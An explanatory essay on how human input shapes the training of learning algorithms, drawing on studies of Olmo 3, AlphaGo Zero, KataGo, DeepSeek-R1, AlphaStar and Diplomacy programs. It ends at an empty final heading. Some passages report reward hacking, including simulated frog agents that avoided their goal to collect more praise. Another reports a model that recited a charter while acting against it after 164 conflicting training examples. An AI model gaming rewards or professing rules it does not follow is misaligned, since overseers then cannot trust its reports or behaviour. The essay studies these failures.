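# Human guidance of powerful learning algorithms: why it often fails and where it still helps

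## How people act on a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm builds a computer program, called a model, from data or experience, where a programmer would otherwise write the instructions by hand. Most strong models today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Human input is anything a person supplies that can change what the model learns. For example, people pick the texts it trains on, write sample answers, grade its outputs, design the network and decide when to stop training. "Learner" is shorthand for the algorithm together with the model in training. Some human input has a large effect, but much of it has little effect, or one that nobody intended, because of how training works.

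### One step of training

Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains the subject with a simple example, the straight line y = ax + b. The parameters are a and b, and each pair of values for them is a different candidate model. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1, and a training example pairs the input x = 3 with the correct answer y = 10. The model predicts 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. With squared error, the usual choice for a line, the loss is (7 − 10)² = 9.

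Gradient descent lowers the loss by making small corrections to the parameters. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates the slope, which is how fast the loss changes as that parameter rises and the other stays fixed. The slope is −18 for a (2 × −3 × 3) and −6 for b (2 × −3). Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter slightly reduces the loss. The algorithm multiplies each slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. At a learning rate of 0.01, a becomes 2.18 and b becomes 1.06. The prediction rises to 7.60 and the loss falls to 5.76. In symbols, this update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient, the list of slopes.

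Fitting a straight line does not require repeated updates, because a formula gives the best a and b directly. A large network has no such formula, so training repeats the update many times. During training, the network acquires features that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, early layers might come to detect edges, and deeper layers might combine them into faces.

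Cotra describes training as a search over programs. People supply a space of candidate models, training data, a measure of performance and a search method, and the algorithm finds the solution. She gives the example of someone who plays noughts and crosses badly but could still list every legal strategy, play them all against each other and keep the winner, without knowing why it wins. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour, and a network with billions of weights has no line of code to correct by hand. A person who wants a particular behaviour has to set up the search so that it produces that behaviour.

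### The stages of a training run

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and each stage gives people a different way to influence it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open Allen Institute for AI model whose larger version has 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so it is about 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. No person labels the text, because the correct answer is simply the next token. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens at this stage. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks this kind of loss for the company's models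 on text kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values.

Midtraining follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more selective set of documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. It describes midtraining as a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second, that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics into general text. Olmo 3's midtraining set had 100 billion tokens, about 1/55 the size of its pretraining text.

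Post-training covers the later stages, in which examples and rewards shape how the model behaves. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. When that data records human actions for the model to copy, the method is called imitation learning. People may not write the examples themselves. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.25 million prompts. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the worked answers, while the team chose the sources and built the filters. The team then used preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to shift probability towards the better one.

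In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards rather than from answers to copy. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action or word, produces several attempts. Each attempt receives a reward, and the update makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. People cannot read millions of attempts, so developers often train a reward model on a limited set of human judgements and use it to score outputs. For mathematics and code, they can use an automatic check, such as a known answer or a unit test (a small program that tests whether another program works). Many developers also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage began. The learner then maximises reward − β × KL, where β is the weight a person gives the penalty. In games, the learner can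 play against copies or past versions of itself, which is called self-play.

### The points of intervention

In *Taking Training Seriously*, Coglianese and Crum (2024) name three ways human guidance can enter training: through the data, the architecture and the loss. A full training run has more. Each of the following is a point of intervention, a place where a person can act while building or training a model.

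- Architecture, the layout of the network. In three of every four layers of Olmo 3, a token can draw only on the 4,096 tokens before it, a limit the designers chose to keep long texts affordable.
- Data. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents, and their first filters threw out about 85% of them.
- Examples. A nurse writes out a good reply to a worried patient, and the developer fine-tunes the model on it.
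- Judgements. Someone reads two summaries of the same article and marks the better one.
- Rewards and automatic checks. A programmer decides that code earns one point if it passes every unit test and nothing otherwise.
- Internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network. A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected a classification. If a radiologist outlines the tumour on a scan, the developer can add a penalty to the loss whenever the map falls somewhere else.
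- Decisions during the run. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, went from 47.6 to 68.1, while a chat benchmark dropped by five points.
- The choice of the final model. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice with the data in different orders, averaged the two sets of weights and compared the results. The averaged model scored 69.7 on mathematics, against 66.8 and 65.4 for its parents.

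These ways of acting on a learning algorithm require very different amounts of human work. An expert needs many hours to outline tumours, while extending a training run takes only one decision, though the extra computing is expensive.

### Two different ways to fail

Human input can make a learner worse at its task, or it can leave the learner just as capable but fail to produce the behaviour people wanted. These two failures are easy to confuse because in both cases people tried to help and didn't get the result they hoped for.

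A sensible choice can reduce performance. Before settling on their fine-tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues tested mixtures on a small scale. A base set of 100,000 worked examples gave an average of 39.2 across nine benchmarks. When they replaced its coding examples with another published collection, Nemotron Code, the average fell to 34.5, and even the two coding benchmarks fell, from 35.4 to 22.6 and from 34.7 to 26.2. One science benchmark rose by two points. Few people would have guessed this pattern from reading the examples. Ettinger and colleagues kept some of Nemotron Code in the final mixture.

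Generous feedback can cause similar problems. *Power to the People*, a review by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues of how people work with learning systems, describes experiments by Knox and Stone in which users taught a simulated frog to reach water by rewarding its moves. People give more praise than blame, so the average step earned positive reward, but reaching the water ended the episode and stopped the reward. Suppose each step earns 1 point and reaching the water earns a bonus of 5. A frog that goes straight there in two steps collects 7 points, while one that wanders for ten steps without arriving collects 10. An algorithm that adds up reward over the long term will learn to wander, and Knox and Stone found that many such agents did avoid the goal, earning high reward while performing the task poorly. Earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking.

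The other failure may not lower any ordinary score. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on documents about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. On new cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. The model still assigned ships, and in conversation it recited the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

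The straight-line example helps explain how this can happen. Loss depends only on the outputs for the training cases, so two policies that give the same outputs on all of those cases have the same loss, and nothing in the fine-tuning data favours the one people had in mind. The policies differ only in generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. A few examples on which their outputs differ can then have more effect than a large body of text describing the right policy.

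The two failures require different tests. A benchmark exposes lost ability, preferably in a held-out evaluation, which uses cases kept out of training and out of the designer's tuning. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and did not run them on Olmo 3 until after its release. Baines and colleagues had to build ship assignments in which charter and profit conflict, because a benchmark on which the two agree would have shown nothing wrong with the model they trained. The well-known claim that general methods beat human knowledge is about performance, so it leaves open whether people can steer what a capable learner does.

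### Watching each change, and watching almost none

With some systems, a person can follow the learning as it happens. Amershi and colleagues call this interactive machine learning and describe its updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately in response to the user, in one particular respect, and by a small amount. The standard example is Crayons, which Fails and Olsen built in 2003. A user with no training in the field brushed over parts of a picture to mark foreground and background, saw how the computer now divided the image, and brushed again wherever it was wrong. Most users said afterwards that they had concentrated on the misclassified parts, which they could do without any theory of learning.

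Amershi and colleagues contrast this with an older workflow that had long gaps between rounds of feedback. In one project, specialists grouped protein structures by computer and took the result to a meeting with biochemists, who told them that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then recomputed everything for the next meeting. They found this so laborious that they developed algorithms to let people inspect many alternative groupings in one sitting.

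Fast feedback changes the user as well. A professional cellist who was training a system to recognise her gestures learned from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Some students on a music course adjusted their goals to what the algorithm could do. In such cases, it is hard to say how much of the finished model came from the person. Related methods divide control differently. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples a person labels. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes machine teaching as giving the human expert explicit control of the training process.

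Interactive learning also works with large modern models, provided that most of the model's weights stay fixed. In *Live Interactive Training for Video Segmentation*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attached a small trainable module to a large model that traces objects through video. After each correction, only the module trains, for about half a second, using the same kind of gradient step as in the straight-line example. It starts afresh with each new video. In one clip of separating playing cards, the number of corrections fell from 14 to 5, and across difficult benchmarks it fell by 18–34%. Those figures come from simulated users who always gave accurate corrections, so tired or careless people might well see a smaller reduction.

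When a large language model is pretrained, the updates come too fast and use too much text for a person to review each one. Each pretraining update of the larger Olmo 3 model was averaged over 8,388,608 tokens. Training on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore took about 656,000 updates over roughly 45 days, or one every six seconds. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 400 hours to read the text for one update. The updates are rapid and incremental, much as in Crayons, but nobody sees what each one changed or makes a correction in response.

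People see summaries of a learning algorithm's progress, such as the loss curve or the benchmark scores of a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that large general-purpose models let people be less constantly involved and move into oversight and occasional feedback. Even this takes computing power, and evaluation alone used between 10 and 20% of Ettinger and colleagues' computing budget while they were developing their recipe for the reasoning models.

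## When human knowledge holds a learner back, and when it needs human examples

People can't review 656,000 updates one at a time, but they can give a learner their knowledge before training begins by writing expert rules into the program, designing its inputs by hand or supplying records of skilled people at work. Researchers did this for decades, and *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that it held them back in the long run.

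### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, describes a four-step pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. The program improves, which they find personally satisfying. After a while the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge begins to hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of using simple methods that keep improving with more computation. The two such methods Sutton names are search, which tries many possibilities before choosing one, and learning.

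The pattern depends on the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more computation becomes available. For example, suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 50 today and gains 2 points whenever computing power doubles, while a general program scores 20 and gains 5. Early comparisons would favor the expert program, which leads for the first nine doublings. The general program draws level at the tenth, when computing power has grown about a thousandfold, and leads from then on.

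Sutton's cases come from four fields. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most computer-chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

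Sutton accepts that building in human knowledge and relying on more computation need not conflict. He thinks they usually do, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, because researchers become attached to their approach, and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. Only the last reason concerns the algorithm. The first two are about how researchers spend their careers, and a large enough laboratory could pursue both approaches.

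Sutton's four histories fit the pattern and are suggestive evidence, but he does not count the cases in which built-in knowledge kept helping. He also doesn't say how long the long run is, so a defender of his argument could dismiss any lasting success of human knowledge as short-term. His vision example contains an exception. Modern networks, he writes, use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat's ear in one corner can recognise it in the others. People built this in because they knew that objects look much the same wherever they appear. Yet Sutton ends the essay by advising researchers not to build in simple ideas about space or symmetries.

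One way to reconcile the two is to separate facts from rules of thumb. A cat that moves across a picture is still a cat, so building that fact into a network does almost no harm. Building in a rule that holds only in most cases is riskier, because a strong learner will eventually encounter the exceptions and the rule will stop it from using them.

### The case for learning from experience

Large language models contain few hand-written rules, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the older argument to this kind of human input. They argue that copying people can make a model competent at many things but probably can't, on its own, produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because a model can't copy a theorem that nobody has thought of. They also expect that human data good enough to improve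 a strong model will run out.

Their alternative is experience, meaning data that a learner produces by acting and observing what happens. This data improves as the learner does, while any fixed procedure for generating examples soon falls behind. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check, began with about 100,000 proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

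Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to rewards. An expert can read a cake recipe and predict whether the cake will be good, or someone can bake the cake and eat it. If the reward comes from the expert's prediction, the learner can never discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as taste reports or exam results, though a learner can exploit a badly chosen measurement too. A learner that copies human reasoning also copies its errors. A model trained a thousand years ago on expert answers might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and training it on more of those answers would not have corrected it. People corrected such ideas by running experiments.

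Silver and Sutton's claim that progress from human data is slowing now looks weaker. Pretraining loss kept falling in OpenAI's later models, reaching the level at which groundbreaking mathematics appeared, although people may not have written all of the training text. Silver and Sutton also concede that reinforcement learning had already mastered many games and simulators with exactly defined rewards but did not carry over to open-ended problems, and that human text gave models their breadth. Even in the future they propose, users would report how satisfied they are, and that feedback would adjust which measurements count as reward, so a small amount of human input would direct a large amount of learning.

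### AlphaGo Zero and the human games

The best-known evidence for both essays comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, and in 2016 one version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

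Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A neural network with random weights looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search program follows 1,600 lines of play into the future, using p to decide which lines to try and v to judge where they lead. The share of its visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide than p. At the end of the game the result z is +1 or −1. Training then lowers the loss

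(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 40%, the update raises the network's figure. The next search starts from a better network, so it finds better moves still.

After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

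That score exaggerates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on identical data, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm, but started from human games and kept some handcrafted inputs. In a later test, a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days was rated 5,185, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. The difference between Master and AlphaGo Lee, which both learned from people, makes up more than three-quarters of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee. Dropping the human material still seems to have helped, since AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

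Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to predict the moves in a database of human games. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly, a record at the time, and in the early hours it played better than the self-taught program. The self-taught program defeated it within a day of training but remained worse at predicting human moves. Imitation learning counts the human move as correct even when it was a mistake, so a network can become excellent at predicting human moves without becoming an excellent player. However, the experiment compares self-play only with pure imitation, not with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Master did.

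AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, even though human players learn them very early.

The program did use some human knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list. They gave it the rules, a scoring method and a network shaped to fit the grid. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing, which turns each position into eight. These are all exact facts about Go. They removed a rule of thumb that all previous programs had used, which stopped a player from filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. The rules were perhaps the most valuable item, because they let the search play out any line of moves and score the result without error.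 Few problems outside games and formal proofs come with such a perfect simulator.

### What Go knowledge was still worth

AlphaGo Zero succeeded without expert features, but such features may still be useful. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) measured what they add. Like AlphaGo Zero, his program, KataGo, starts from random play and sees no human games. But its network receives a few inputs that a Go player would think of, including how many empty points surround a group, which areas are permanently safe and which stones a ladder would capture. The ladder input gives KataGo a tactic that AlphaGo Zero discovered only late in training.

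Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, removing one component at a time. The full program reached 1,329 Elo. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small rules for finishing games quickly, it reached 1,168 and would have needed about 1.55 times as much training as the full version to reach the same strength.

Another addition from Go helped slightly more. A game's result tells the network only whether it won or lost, after hundreds of moves. Wu also made the network predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. If the network misjudges one corner and loses the game, the error now shows up in that corner, so the update can correct its judgment there. Removing these targets cut the rating to 1,139, equivalent to a factor of 1.65 in training time.

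The two factors multiply to about 2.6, while Wu's four improvements that use no knowledge of Go multiply to about 3.6. These results fit easily with Sutton's argument, since two days of training is the short term and the factor of 1.55 is worth less than one doubling of computing power. Still, the inputs behind that factor cut the computing bill by about a third. Wu's experiments do not show whether the advantage would last in a much longer run.

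### Reasoning without human examples

Language models offer a similar comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, to reason without showing it any worked solutions in post-training. The company started with a pretrained model and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check.

For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A correct mathematical answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. The training method then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

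advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 use the right format. The accuracy rewards then average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. Guo and colleagues also kept the KL penalty small and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which let the policy move far from its starting point.

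After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it had been given no examples of this to imitate. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human solutions would have discouraged this behavior, because people often leave out their checks and false starts when they write up an answer.

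R1-Zero had already learned a great deal from human writing by then. Its pretraining data contained 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, including much worked mathematics and code. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, so that reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

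That matters because the model learns nothing about getting a question right if all 16 attempts fail in the same way. Every reward then equals the average, so the formula above gives every attempt an advantage of zero. On a question that the model solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 93% chance of including at least one success. If the model's chance were one in a million, only about one group in 60,000 would include a success. R1-Zero needed no human examples in its last stage of training because it had already learned from so many during pretraining.

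### Why DeepSeek brought human examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added training on several thousand examples before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe the motive as "primarily product-driven", since users like first-person reasoning that sounds like someone thinking aloud. They also warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

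R1-Zero worked out these solutions, and filters kept the attempts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote many more in the same style, and people checked the output. So the human contribution was mainly to how the reasoning reads.

The scores below, all from Guo and colleagues, compare R1-Zero with the first checkpoint that used the new examples and with the finished R1.

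| Test | R1-Zero | First checkpoint with the examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (comparison of general answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

At the first checkpoint, mathematics scores dropped sharply while instruction-following improved by 25 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, so more examples might have done less damage. Later training, including more reinforcement learning on reasoning, restored the AIME score but did not fully restore scores on the other mathematics test or the science test. The final model also learned from much other data and from rewards for helpfulness, so we can't tell from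 the table how much of its improvement in general conversation came from the early examples.

DeepSeek also rewarded the model directly for keeping to one language. The extra reward was the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, so a passage with 90 such words in 100 earned 0.9. The model did not need to keep to one language to solve problems, and Guo and colleagues found that the reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. They kept it anyway because it let people read the reasoning.

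For tasks such as writing, which had no automatic check, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples. It ran reinforcement learning on these tasks for only hundreds of steps, because a longer run might have taught the model to exploit an unreliable reward.

### When trial and error never reaches a good strategy

R1-Zero started from a model that was already right some of the time, but a learner that starts from nothing in a complicated world may never have a success to learn from. One example is StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. A match takes thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and the main reward arrives only at the end.

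Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of aircraft in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Once their program, AlphaStar, has learned to fight well with ground troops, if it builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, and training pushes it back towards ground troops. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to build them and handle them well, over thousands of steps, before it had any reason to do either.

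Suppose, to simplify, that a strategy earns a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row. A learner that makes each correct choice 10% of the time completes the sequence once in 10²⁰ games on average. A learner that has copied people and gets each choice right 80% of the time completes it in about 1% of games, which is often enough to learn from.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept its choices close to those of the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues also sampled strategies from human games, such as the order in which a player built their first 20 buildings and units, and gave some of the programs extra reward for following them.

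To measure what each use contributed, they ran smaller experiments on one map, with both sides playing the same race (faction). With no human data, AlphaStar reached 149 Elo. On this scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy reached 1,020. Adding the KL penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540.

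Having any human data at all made the largest difference. More surprisingly, starting from human play and then training freely gained only 84 points over pure imitation, while keeping the policy close to human play during training gained another 380. Human examples were therefore useful throughout the run, because they kept a range of sensible strategies available for the learner to improve.

These experiments were limited to 10¹⁰ steps, so AlphaStar might still succeed from scratch with far more computation. A comparison with Go suggests why this would be hard. In Go, search with an exact simulator can find a better move in nearly every position, and the network can learn from it immediately. AlphaStar did not use such a search, and it could see only part of what its opponent was doing.

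AlphaStar learned from human examples and still surpassed most of the people it copied. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning then took the full system above 99.8%. Silver and Sutton's ceiling applies to learners that only imitate, so a learner that starts with imitation can pass it through reinforcement learning.

### Why self-play works against opponents and fails with partners

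There is a mathematical reason to trust self-play in two-player zero-sum games such as one-on-one StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a minimax strategy, which guarantees the best result a player can be sure of against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each option at random a third of the time, and no opponent can beat this on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that sound self-play methods converge to such a strategy given enough computing power and memory. The learner needs no information about how people play, because unusual human habits cannot make it lose on average in a balanced game.

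Cooperation has no such guarantee. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Two copies of a program trained together on this task will settle on one side and score perfectly. If they settle on left and the program later meets a person who keeps right, it will fail, and its training scores would not have predicted the failure. More training only reinforces its convention. A task with ten independent choices of this kind has 1,024 equally good conventions, so a program that picks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of matching its partner on all ten. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, because programs that invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not invent English.

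The board game Diplomacy tests whether a learner needs human examples. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write down their moves in secret. A unit can support another player's attack, and players need this help to make progress. In the "no-press" version players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. A program called DORA learned by self-play, without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone other than copies of itself.

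### Staying close to human play

To make a program that people could cooperate with, Bakhtin and colleagues built on a method called piKL. It starts by training a policy τ to imitate recorded human games. When the program plans a move, it then chooses a policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected reward and λ is a number that sets how much departures from human play cost. This is the KL penalty from language-model training with a model of human play as its reference. If the expected reward of each action a is Q(a), the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). An action therefore does well if people often choose it, if it earns a high reward, or both.

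Suppose the program can either support a neighbour or launch a surprise attack. In this position, people support 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Supporting is worth 0.50 and attacking 0.60. With λ = 0.1, the odds of attacking are (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × e¹ = 0.30, so the program attacks 23% of the time. This mixture scores 0.516 after the penalty is subtracted. Copying people exactly would score 0.510, and always attacking would score 0.370 because it departs so far from what people do. With λ = 1, the program attacks 11% of the time, which is close to the human rate. With λ = 0.01, it attacks more than 99.9% of the time because the penalty is very small.

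Any single value of λ the designer chooses is a compromise, because a program with a high λ copies human mistakes, while one with a low λ may predict that other players will make moves no person would make. Diplodocus, a program by Bakhtin and colleagues, avoids this by using several values. While planning, it models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some of which play very much like humans. It then picks its own move with a low λ, looking for a strong reply to roughly human behavior.

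Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Since seven players share the points, an average player would score about 14%. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, higher than anyone else who played more than two games. DORA, which was trained without human data, scored 13%. A program that had learned the best reply to an imitation of human players scored 23%. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

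Each program played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus beats the best people or the 23% program. Its lead over DORA is nearly three times the statistical error of the difference, so that result is much harder to attribute to chance.

A separate set of games between programs helps show which use of human data mattered. DORA, which started from nothing, again scored 13%. A version that first imitated human games and then trained by ordinary self-play scored only 15%, and its play drifted away from human habits during training. The two versions of Diplodocus, which kept the human policy in place throughout training, scored 28% and 29%. AlphaStar also gained from using human data throughout training, but it gained more from starting with the imitation policy. That start accounted for 871 of the 1,391 points that human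 data added to its rating, and the KL penalty and the human strategies accounted for the other 520.

### Cooperation without human data

Records of human play are one source of realistic training partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a varied group of artificial partners can replace them in a simpler setting. The setting was a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, make tomato soup and earn the same reward for each dish they deliver.

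Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 programs separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Some will learn to pass on the left and others on the right. The researchers save each program at the start of training, when it has no skill, again when it has reached half its final score, and at the end. They then train a new program to cooperate with all 96 of these partners, whose behaviour stays fixed. Because the partners cannot adopt a convention from the new program, it has to adapt to what each one does.

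In a study with 114 people, teams that included this program delivered more soup than teams with any of three alternatives, one of which had trained alongside a model of human players. Participants also preferred this program as a partner. Training with weak partners was essential, because a program trained only with experts doesn't learn how to handle a partner who stands still in a doorway. When Strouse and colleagues trained the program only with fully skilled partners, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and deliveries with a partner that acted at random fell from 8.6 to 1.0.

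The study undermines the claim that cooperation always needs human data, though the rival agent trained with a model built from little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each of five kitchens and used only half of the data to build that model. A model based on thousands of games might have done better. They suggest combining the two approaches by training with varied partners that also play like people.

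People still made important choices in this experiment, including what to reward and which kinds of variety to include. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of partners can reflect the researchers' own biases. They also caution that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large group of partners. The kitchen game has few enough conventions for 32 independent runs to cover most of what a person might do, but Diplomacy has far more. If programs had to invent their own languages, a group could need to be very large to include one that used English.

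## How few human judgements reach a training run, and how to choose them

People play games whether or not anyone is training a model, so records of games already exist, but someone has to read and judge a model's newest answers. At one minute each, a person can judge 480 answers in an eight-hour day, while a large training run produces millions.

### What one comparison can supply

Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Someone who reads two summaries and marks the better one therefore supplies at most one bit on average. If the learner could already predict the choice with probability p, the answer adds only

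H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99.

A set of 100,000 comparisons supplies at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. A token of text that a model predicted with 50% probability also carries one bit, so the whole set carries at most as much information as 100,000 such tokens, about the length of a novel. Pretraining for the larger Olmo 3 model used 5.5 trillion tokens.

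The shortage of human judgements is just as clear in reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 512 outputs, or about 5.3 million in total. People comparing 100,000 pairs would have seen 200,000 outputs, less than 4% of the total. One person judging an output a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to judge them all. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a single output could run to 32,768 tokens, which takes more than an hour and a half to read.

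A reward model trained on a few judgements can score many outputs. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for the finished R1 on 66,000 pairs of answers, which were judged by another of its models rather than by people. That model compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference.

The number of bits people provide limits how much they can tell a learner, but a few judgements can still have a large effect if they answer the right questions. Ten bits are enough to pick one candidate out of 1,024, and 164 examples were enough to overturn the trading-ship charter.

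### Choosing the questions

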